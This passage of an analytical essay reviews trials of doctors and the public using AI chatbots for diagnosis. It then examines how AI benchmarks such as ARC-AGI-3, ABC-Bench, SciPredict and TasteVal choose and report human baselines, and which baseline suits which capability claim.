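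Users fell much further below the models' own accuracy on the diagnosis (about 60 points) than on the action (about 12). People can often choose the right action without knowing the condition. Someone with a terrible headache can go to hospital without having heard of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a kind of bleeding around the brain. The models alone also got the action wrong almost half the time, so accuracy had less room to fall.

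### Where did the information go?

The researchers read 30 of the conversations. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, according to Nature Asia (2026), and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab, told Science News that people tend to reveal details slowly rather than all at once.

Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice. Two participants given the haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o correctly advised getting medical help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and advised rest in a dark room, which could have been fatal. A doctor would probably have mentioned the sudden onset, because it is a standard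 warning sign of a bleed.

Information also got lost on the way back, as participants sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Losses in the two directions multiply. Suppose that people describe the scenario well enough to get the right diagnosis from the model in 70% of conversations, and that they accept it half the time:

0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35

In this invented example, perfect descriptions would raise the final score only to about 48% (0.95 × 0.50), while accepting every correct diagnosis would raise it to 70%. Thirty conversations are too few to tell which problem was bigger in the real trial.

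The participants were also describing someone else's symptoms. Real patients can answer follow-up questions about how they feel, but they may be frightened, and nobody has written out the relevant facts for them. The models in this trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at eliciting missing details. No one appears to have published a comparable trial of the public using 2026 models.

### Fifty doctors with GPT-4

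*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial with doctors, run in late 2023. The 50 participants were 26 attendings, who have finished their training, and 24 residents, who are still in it. They had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored all of this, not just the final diagnosis.

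The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors with their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference works. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points, so GPT-4 could have raised doctors' scores moderately or lowered them slightly. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

That 92% shows what GPT-4 could do for someone who had practised with it. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, and they always included the whole case. The doctors got no training in writing prompts, and 29 of the 50 had never used a chatbot or used one less than once a month. Doctors who used one at least once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4, and the others lost half a point. Attendings gained half a point and residents gained 3. These differences could easily be due to chance, so the trial is weak evidence about which doctors use AI best.

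An obvious explanation is that the doctors told GPT-4 too little. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, using the chat logs from this trial and a companion trial about treatment decisions. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, while others pasted in parts of it, summarised it in their own words or typed short queries as if into a search engine. One who wrote summaries said, "I don't want to feel like I'm outsourcing all of my thinking".

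Pasting in the whole case was not associated with higher scores. The doctors chose how to use GPT-4 and may have typed short queries when they already knew most of the answer, which would hide some of the benefit of pasting. But if missing information had been the main problem, the doctors who pasted in everything should have scored much closer to GPT-4 alone. It seems more likely that they got good answers and made little use of them.

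### Would training or a better model help?

Later trials changed the model, the way it gave advice or the doctors' preparation, and most found larger gains. In the companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to care for patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a custom version of GPT-4 instructed to work with the doctor on the diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% and 82% in the two ways of working with it that were tested, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

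Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, among the 58 doctors, those who then used GPT-4o averaged 71% and those who used conventional online resources averaged 43%. The gain was far larger than in the American trial. Because both groups had taken the training, the trial shows how much GPT-4o helped trained doctors, not how much the training helped. The doctors without GPT-4o also scored much lower than their counterparts in the American trial, which left more room for improvement.

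*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, gave doctors with the same amount of training either error-free advice or advice that contained mistakes. According to Sánchez's (2026) review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, the mistakes misled doctors despite their training.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors on difficult kidney cases. Doctors in the AI group first listed up to three diagnoses alone, then saw a fixed set of suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their list. They couldn't prompt GPT-5 themselves, so they couldn't leave out information it needed. Their final lists contained the right diagnosis 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI and 77.1% for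 GPT-5 alone.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, naming the condition (Bean and colleagues) | Over 40% | Under 35% | 95% |
| Doctors, GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Doctors, customised GPT-4 (*From Tool to Teammate*) | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Doctors, GPT-5, kidney cases (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

All of these trials used written cases, and a benefit is harder to find with real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not physicians. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the difference favoured AI but was not statistically significant. Because failures were so rare, even very good advice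 could have prevented only a few.

### Why did doctors leave out good advice?

In 178 answers in the kidney trial, the doctor's first list was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers (48%) and left the rest wrong.

The doctors were much better at keeping their own correct answers. Of 69 answers that were right at first, the doctors changed only one to a wrong answer after seeing an incorrect suggestion. But the 69 appear to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with. If so, the share of wrong suggestions that misled a doctor must have been somewhat higher than one in 69.

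Doctors in the AI group also did worse than the other group before they saw any suggestions (25.4% against 37.2%). They may have tried less hard because they expected help. The final difference between the groups, about 20 points, is therefore a fairer measure of the benefit than the AI group's improvement of 32 points.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found something similar with a much newer model. The latest version of their study includes a trial from April 2026, in which 101 American generalist doctors wrote plans for cases that a generalist would normally send to a specialist for advice. Each doctor did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any resource they liked. The doctors did better when AI was available, but not as well as the best models alone.

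Only 72 of the 101 doctors sent the GPT-5.4 assistant any messages, and those 72 averaged 1.8 messages per case. They also left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans.

Some of this shortfall may come from the scoring. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a plan's recommendations that are right) with recall (the share of the right recommendations that the plan includes):

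F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a patient needs ten things done. A doctor lists five of them and nothing else, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A model lists nine of them along with three mistakes, for a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.82. The model scores higher even though only the model made mistakes. In the real scores, steps that could cause or prevent serious harm counted for more, so a dangerous mistake would have lowered the model's score more than it does here.

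An AI grader marked the plans and often counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it. A doctor who didn't tell the patient to come back if the symptoms got worse, because it seemed too obvious to write down, would lose points. Wu and colleagues asked both the doctors and the models for complete plans, but doctors used to writing short notes may not have taken this literally.

### So which group used the chatbot better?

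The answer depends on which scores one compares, but neither group got much out of AI. The doctors gained 2 points from GPT-4, and in the Oxford trial, people with a model did about 5 points worse than people with a search engine. The doctors came closer to the score of the model alone, falling 16 points short, while the public fell about 60 points short at naming the condition. That smaller shortfall doesn't mean the doctors used AI better, because they could score 74% without it.

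Even these comparisons are shaky. The public had to name a condition, while the doctors also earned points for their reasoning and next steps, and could score well on those even with the wrong diagnosis. The studies also used different models and gave the doctors without AI different resources. Doctors working without GPT-4 could use medical reference works, but those working without AI in the kidney trial could not, which probably made GPT-5 look more useful.

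To test this directly, researchers could give doctors and laypeople the same cases, with and without the same model, and separately score what people told the model, how good its replies were, and what people concluded. They could also show each group the replies the other had received, to find out whether doctors are better at asking or at judging the answers. If laypeople who read the replies to doctors' questions did nearly as well as the doctors, most of the doctors' advantage would come from asking better questions.

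No one appears to have run a test like this. The closest studies compare more and less experienced doctors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases of rare blood diseases. Blood specialists did better than the others at first, but after everyone had seen a model's suggestions, the levels no longer differed significantly. With seven doctors at each level, the study could have missed sizeable differences. Bentegeac and colleagues also found no clear sign that kidney specialists gained more or less than other doctors, but their trial was too small to settle the question.

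Medical students can gain a lot too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed cases of diseases such as lupus. Those with a model got 77.5% right, and those without one got 32.4%. Students are not experts, but they know enough medicine to understand the question and the answer. The results suggest that a person may not need to be a specialist to use a model's diagnosis, but they don't show that someone with no medical training could use it.

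### When do a person and an AI beat either alone?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for a general pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered many fields besides medicine, and each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine the results, the researchers converted each one to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

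People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds in photos, helped by an AI that was equally accurate at both. The first three rows below are the experiment's results. The last two are a rough calculation that assumes people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's and that people changed their minds only when the AI disagreed.

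| | Fake reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| When only one was right, how often people chose correctly | 60% | 86% |
| How often they would have been correct by always choosing the better one | 69% | 61% |

In every 100 reviews, the person and the AI would both be right in about 40 (0.55 × 0.73), and exactly one of them would be right in about 48. To reach 69% overall, people had to choose correctly in 29 of those 48, or 60%. Always siding with the AI would have been correct in 33, so people's own judgement made the result worse. With the birds, people chose correctly far more often than they would have by always trusting themselves, so they did better than either the person or the AI alone.

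As with the novices in the biology study, overruling the AI improves results only for people who are usually right when they disagree with it. The doctors in the kidney trial kept nearly all their own correct answers but rejected about half of GPT-5's corrections, so they scored well below GPT-5 alone.

Expertise didn't clearly matter in the meta-analysis. Its participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and participant type had no significant effect. But the doctors mostly did medical tasks and the online workers did other things, so the comparison can't show how the two groups would do on the same task.

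### Does the pattern still hold?

The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly predate chatbots. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed list of options, and on these, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. On tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, the combination seemed to do slightly better, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance.

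The newer medical trials fit half of the pattern well. GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors working alone, and doctors using a model fell short of the models' best performance. This was true even when doctors wrote open-ended plans, so a creative task doesn't seem to prevent the shortfall once the AI is far enough ahead.

The other half, in which people are better and gain from AI help, probably applies to fewer tasks than it did in 2023, but it may still apply to a good deal of real medical work. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review in which language models outperformed people in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Many of the models in those studies are presumably out of date now.

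Doctors can still add something useful to a better model's advice. Wu and colleagues calculated that if doctors had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than GPT-5.4. The doctors' plans therefore included useful things that GPT-5.4 had missed. However, the doctors usually sent it one or two short messages, and it might have missed less with a better prompt.

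People might also learn when to trust a model if they could see how their decisions turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the studies in the meta-analysis and found only 10 of the 74 papers in which any participants were told whether their answers were right. In the studies with feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and in the others they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). The evidence for a difference is weak, but it was stronger where the AI also explained its advice. In those studies, g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

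That fits with research on expert performance, in which people rarely improve without feedback. But none of these studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about the studies may explain the difference.

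## Whom do current AI evaluations use as human baselines?

The people used as human baselines in AI evaluations range from members of the public who had never seen the test to specialists who first spent hours reading about the field. Nearly all of them worked without AI, even though many professionals now use it every day. Four evaluations from 2026 show how the designs vary.

For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation had members of the general public play its puzzle games, which come without instructions. For *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), biologists who could program did molecular biology tasks at a computer. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), scientists predicted the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI researchers and AI models choose experiments and learn from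 the results.

| Evaluation | Baseliners | Time and help | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | General public, about 10 per game | Up to 30 minutes per game | Median number of moves among people who finished |
| ABC-Bench | Biologists with Python experience, 9 to 13 per task | Up to 5 hours per task, no AI | Mean and median |
| SciPredict | Scientists matched to questions by subfield | Two attempts, the second with background notes | Average accuracy |
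| TasteVal | 24 AI researchers, at least two per task | Up to 120 hours per task, with an AI agent to write and run the code | Best attempt |

### What does "solvable by humans" mean?

In ARC-AGI-3, players see a grid of coloured squares and have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation recruited people in San Francisco without selecting them for any skill. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and gave them one attempt at each game. It excluded a few people who rushed through the games with little effort. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports 486 participants, while the foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458, perhaps because of these exclusions.

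ARC Prize describes the test as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished every level. The foundation revised or dropped games that didn't meet this standard, so the 100% partly reflects how it chose the games and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. Across the 25 public games, people solved the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two of 14 solved the hardest. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder than the public ones.

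A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people:

score on a level = (human baseline moves ÷ model's moves)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25% on that level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Models can get a small bonus for beating the baseline, but score zero on levels they don't finish.

The human baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. If only a third of players finish a level, the median finisher did better than about five sixths of all players. A model that scores 100% therefore did much better than the average member of the public, at least on the harder levels.

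ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline, but switched to the median because a lucky early choice could let someone finish in very few moves. If five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 moves and a model takes 48, the model scores 25% against the second-best player (24 moves) and 39% against the median (30 moves). In practice, the switch and a higher cap on level scores together raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point.

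A model's harness can matter far more than the choice of human baseline. The harness is the software that controls what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). The human baseline was the same both times.

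It is debatable which score is the fairer comparison with people. Human players can see the screen and remember what happened ten minutes ago, so a harness that gives a model clear images and a good memory may simply remove a disadvantage. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a harness. With it, Claude Opus 5.0 scored 100% on the public games, up from about 41%, and used 57% fewer moves than the human baseline.

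But a harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the games. The foundation tested one that raised an older model's score on one game from 0% to 97% but left it at 0% on another, which suggests that the harness's strategies suited only some games. Members of the public started without such preparation.

### What can an expert do in five hours?

Liu and colleagues chose their biologists much more carefully. They checked CVs and required a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work (copying and joining DNA), and at least two years of Python programming. The experts averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks. Every AI model tested beat the median expert, excluding tasks that models refused to do.

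The experts may have been capable of more. They spent 175 hours on about 36 attempts, or nearly five hours per attempt, so many of them probably ran up against the five-hour limit. They earned $200 for each task they finished, regardless of quality, or about $40 an hour if they used all the time. By comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn put the average salary of TasteVal's experts at $119 an hour.

The tasks also required skill in both biology and programming. Some experts made mistakes in the biology, and others understood the biology but made mistakes in the code. In a company, a biologist and a programmer might share this work, and together they could well do better than one person who meets the minimum requirements in both. The requirements are also markers of expertise rather than evidence of performance, and similar markers predicted accuracy poorly among the life scientists in Burgman and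 colleagues' workshops.

Beating the median expert can be easier than it sounds. Suppose seven of nine experts score 0% on a task and the other two score 90%. The mean is 20% but the median is 0%, so a model that scores 5% beats the median expert while remaining far behind the two who could do the task. When many people fail completely, readers need to see the individual scores.

To keep the baseline unaided, Liu and colleagues told the experts not to use AI, took screenshots through Upwork, the freelancing website, and compared the experts' answers with answers from AI models. Without such checks, some baseliners might use a chatbot, and the "human" score would partly measure the chatbot. Evaluators will probably find this harder to prevent as people get used to working with AI. METR has already had trouble finding developers willing to work without it.

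### Experts in which field?

Someone with a PhD is an expert in one field and a novice in most others. *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023), a well-known test that used this fact, contains 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. People with similar qualifications in other fields got 34% right, even though they could search the web and spent an average of over half an hour on each question.

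The real gap is larger than those scores suggest because each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, then

share known = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

On this assumption, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the skilled non-experts about 12%. Both groups were highly educated, so general intelligence and a search engine did not make up for a lack of training in the field. The best AI models have since outscored both groups, but if the test had included only one group, a score of 50% could have meant better or worse than people with PhDs, depending on which group it was.

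Evaluators often use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts tended to get right and most of the non-experts got wrong. This is a good way to find questions that need expertise, but it also guarantees a large gap between the two groups on those questions, so their original answers can't fairly measure its size. A fair measurement would require new people to answer the questions.

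Sehwag and colleagues divided expertise more finely. They recruited one group of experts to write 405 questions from experiments published after March 2025, in 33 subfields, and another group to answer them. The second group got about 20% right. AI models, mostly from late 2025, got between 14% and 26%.

The best models were more accurate on average than the experts, but the experts were much better at judging when they were right. The experts also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% regardless of their feasibility ratings.

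This could matter more to a laboratory than the average. In a simplified example, an expert is 80% accurate on one question in five and 5% accurate on the rest:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%

A laboratory could rely on this expert's confident predictions and run experiments for everything else. It could not do this with a model that has the same average score but is right 20% of the time on every question, because the laboratory would not know which predictions to trust.

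Matching experts to subfields is harder when problems aren't labeled by subfield. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a Microsoft study, published in *Science* in October 2026, that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
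|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Journals publish cases like the hard ones partly because they puzzled the doctors who saw them. A generalist would normally call a specialist about such a patient, so the 36% figure measures what generalists can do when they aren't allowed to refer anyone, not how often the medical system as a whole would find the answer. The AI's lead was smaller on the emergency cases (33 points instead of 47), which are closer to what many generalists see, but it was still very large.

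Specialists would make a stronger baseline, but it isn't obvious which ones. A heart specialist might do no better than a generalist on a rare infection. If the researchers gave each case to a specialist in the right disease, they would give away part of the diagnosis, because working out what kind of problem a patient has is often much of the work. A fairer test might let generalists consult specialists of their choice, as they do in hospitals, though it would be slower and more expensive.

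Access to reference materials probably affected the physicians' scores too. In an earlier version of this research, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), physicians who couldn't look anything up got only about 20% of the hard cases right. Physicians in the new study had reference materials and scored 16 points higher, though the two groups may have differed in other ways that explain part of the gap. A reader who saw only the earlier result would have thought much less of doctors' diagnostic skill.

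### How much does knowing the task help?

Experts in a field may still be new to a particular task. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to complete real tasks from METR's own software projects as the people who maintained the code. The contractors were also skilled programmers, so most of the difference probably came from not knowing the code.

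This affects how capable AI looks, because METR measures a model by its "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a person needs for it. If a maintainer can fix a certain kind of bug in half an hour and a contractor needs five hours, a model that fixes half of such bugs has a time horizon of half an hour or five hours, depending on whose time is used.

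Both the contractors' and the maintainers' times are valid baselines. A contractor is more like a model in that both start without the maintainers' knowledge. But a company that wants to know whether AI would save its staff time needs to know how long its own staff take. Familiarity also seemed to matter in METR's first trial with experienced developers, where AI slowed them down most on the tasks they knew best.

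Han and colleagues describe another attempt to separate familiarity from general ability. GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in browser games, has a "novice" and an "expert" human score. Each score comes from one computer science graduate student, and the expert had studied the rules and practised the controls beforehand. With one person in each role, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores is due to practice and how much to other differences between the students. The novice was also new only to these games, and is probably better with computers than most people.

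Jaffe and Sherburn tried to familiarise their experts with the problem before the test began. They recruited people with research experience related to the task who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short review. During this time, the experts had only a rough description of the problem, so they couldn't start solving it.

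In the test, the experts described experiments in words, and an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code and ran it. The AI models being tested gave their instructions to the same agent. This removes differences in programming skill, so the score reflects the choice of experiments. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which was the part of the work that Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure.

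The experts still had to learn how to give the agent instructions. An automatic monitor rejected about six proposals per attempt from the experts, compared with fewer than one from the best models. Three quarters of these rejections were for descriptions that left out too much detail. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing time and the last ten, so the experts evidently improved with practice.

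These rejections used none of the experts' computing time, so they may not have lowered scores much. But they show how a test of one skill can accidentally measure another. Riedl and Weidmann's results suggested that skill with AI is partly separate from domain skill. An expert who designs excellent experiments but describes them badly to an agent might seem less skilled than they are, especially in a shorter test.

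### The average person or the best one?

The human score also depends on which result the evaluators report. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task, which is a higher standard than the average attempt. The gap between the two depends on how many people attempted the task.

If two people's scores are a and b, the better score is

better score = (a + b) ÷ 2 + |a − b| ÷ 2

The better of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap between two randomly chosen experts is about 1.13 standard deviations, so the better expert is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Each additional expert raises the expected best score, but by less than the one before.

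The table applies this to invented experts whose scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10.

| People tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 65.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 68.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 71.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75.4 |

A model that scores 67 here would beat the average expert and the expected best score of two experts, but not the expected best of three. Evaluators could therefore change their conclusion just by recruiting a third expert.

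TasteVal had 24 experts for eight tasks, so an even split would be three per task, and the best of three would be expected to score 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. On tasks with only two experts, the figure would be 0.56. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the real scores may not follow a bell curve and the experts varied a lot. With so few experts, even the best attempt can be poor. If half of all experts are below average, both experts on a two-person task will be below average a quarter of the time.

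Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing time than the best expert to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). They averaged the model's results over six attempts per task, so they compared its typical performance with the best human performance. Its lead over the average expert must have been larger.

The gap in cost was even larger. An expert's attempt cost an average of $9,123, mostly salary, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one human attempt, an evaluator could run the model 32 times and keep the best result.

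However, the experiment shows only that Opus 5.5 beat the best of two or three well-qualified researchers on tasks with quick, clear feedback. It didn't test whether Opus 5.5 would beat the best researcher at a leading AI company.

Some tests pick the best person separately for every question, which sets a much higher standard. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of the first ARC test, reported two human scores. One was people's average accuracy, and the other, called "human best", was the share of puzzles that anyone in the study had solved. To see how far apart these can be, suppose that ten people try each puzzle and each has a 30% chance of solving it. The average score is 30%. But the chance that at least one person solves a given puzzle is

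1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

"People score 30%" and "humans can solve 97% of the puzzles" would both be true, although no one in the group solves anywhere near 97% alone. ARC-AGI-3 includes a game only if at least two people finish it, which is slightly stricter than requiring only one. About 85% of the puzzles in this example would meet that rule.

The organisers of the first ARC test had not collected an official human baseline under consistent conditions. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), two people initially tried the first test's private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. Their scores showed that the puzzles could be solved, but two people are too few to show how well the public would do. ARC-AGI-3's several hundred participants are a big improvement.

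### What do the reports leave out?

Many reports don't include a human score. Kang and colleagues' audit of image-understanding tests found that only 49 of the 101 reports included one, only 21 also gave the number of people tested, and a single report gave the screen resolution.

Of the 47 human scores that the reports gave, 40 were above 70%. Test designers often use such scores to argue that a test is easy for people and therefore a fair challenge for AI. Kang and colleagues point out that some of the human studies may have been done carefully, even though the reports don't describe them. But a reader who sees a human score of 95% can't tell whether it came from 200 strangers or two of the researchers' colleagues.

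Small changes to the questions can affect human scores as much as the choice of people. When Kang and colleagues replaced two-option questions with the original versions, which had up to five options, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. They recommend giving people and models the same questions, options and scoring. They also recommend letting people read the question first and look at the image for as long as they like, since that is closest to how models take the test.

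STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological tests, calls for much more than most of these reports provide. Most of it would also work for other tests. For each item, it sets a minimum standard and a higher one for full credit.

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications, with specific fields for experts | How the evaluators recruited them |
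| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | The margin of error, and why this summary is appropriate |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, and how long people actually took |

Evaluators must also disclose anything about recruitment that could bias the sample, such as taking all the experts from one research group. They must mention important differences between the human and AI tests, such as people answering only questions in their own field. This would help with tests like SciPredict, where each expert is a specialist but the model has to answer every question.

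A company can leave out a human baseline if it explains why, for example because collecting one would be too expensive or legally difficult, or because older models already scored far above experts. The company then has to offer another comparison, such as a threshold set by independent experts or, if its own model isn't among the most advanced, the score of a stronger model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that relying on comparisons with other models can hide a worrying level of ability, because those models keep getting more capable too.

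The standard also requires companies to include details of the baseline in their own reports, even if someone else collected the baseline. This matters for tests like ABC-Bench, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both used to assess their models. Readers of a company's report might see only that the model beat the expert baseline, but to judge that claim they would need to know that the experts had five hours per task, earned $200 for each task they finished, and had average scores between 20% and 33%.

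## Which human baseline fits which claim?

Even a carefully measured human score can be the wrong baseline for a particular claim. In the invented test, for example, whether 75 is a good score for the model working alone depends on which people it is compared with.

| The model's 75 compared with | Human score | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 20 | The model does far better than laypeople |
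| Novices with AI | 60 | The model does better alone than with a novice in charge |
| Average experts without AI | 70 | The model does slightly better than experts who work without AI |
| Average experts with AI | 80 | Experts can still improve on the model's work |

The developer could truthfully advertise that the model beats experts, even though anyone with access to the model would still get better answers by hiring one. The comparison is also only with the average expert. If experts' unaided scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about three in ten experts beat the model, and we would expect the best of ten to score about 85.

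The same ambiguity affects safety policies. Many developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they would take extra precautions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert-level work without specifying whether the humans have AI. If a company promised extra safeguards for any model that outperforms experts, the model in this example would need them if the comparison is with experts working without AI (75 against 70), but not if it is with experts using AI (75 against 80).

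### Which people should evaluators test?

| Claim | People to test | Tools | What the result would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do a professional's job | Working professionals in the right specialism | Their normal tools, including AI if they normally use it | Whether AI can do the parts of the job that aren't in the test |
| AI exceeds the best humans | Top performers, chosen by their results | Whatever helps them most, with and without AI | Whether AI would beat top people who didn't take part |
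| AI enables novices to cause harm | Novices similar to those who might misuse it | The internet, plus AI for a random half | What an organised group or a partly trained person could do |
| AI speeds up experts | Experts doing their own work | Normal tools, plus the AI for a random half of the tasks | Whether AI could do the work without them |
| AI serves ordinary users well | People similar to the actual users | The AI, compared with what they would use otherwise | The best results a skilled user could get |

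An employer who replaces a translator with AI usually replaces a typical one. To test a claim that AI can do a professional's job, evaluators should therefore recruit ordinary professionals, check that they are competent, and report how widely their scores vary. Keeping only the top scorers would set a higher standard than the job requires.

Evaluators need outstanding people to test a claim about the best humans. Ratings identify them in chess, but most fields have nothing similar. TasteVal had at least two researchers attempt each task and used the best attempt, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their measure of a model's efficiency depends on how skilled those researchers were. They barred the researchers from using AI to design experiments, so their result doesn't show that a model beats top researchers who use AI for this.

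The claim that AI enables novices to cause harm is about a change in what novices can do, so testing it requires comparing novices who have AI with novices who don't. The model's standalone score is a poor substitute for the score of novices using it. In the invented example, it would suggest that novices can now reach 75, but those with AI reach only 60. Unaided experts are a useful second comparison because they show whether novices with AI have reached a professional's level. In the example they haven't, since the experts score 70.

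Researchers can't recruit people who are planning an attack, so they use stand-ins. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of how AI affects human performance. They warn that students and professionals have different motives and constraints from real attackers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects most laboratory studies to use college students, who are likely to be motivated and to know how to use AI already. It also notes that a trial of people working alone may not represent threats from groups or institutions well.

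One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into a negative result, because a trial can cover only some of the routes an attacker might take. The expert also pointed out that a trial measures how well people use AI now. A decision about releasing a model may depend on how well they will use it after a few years of practice.

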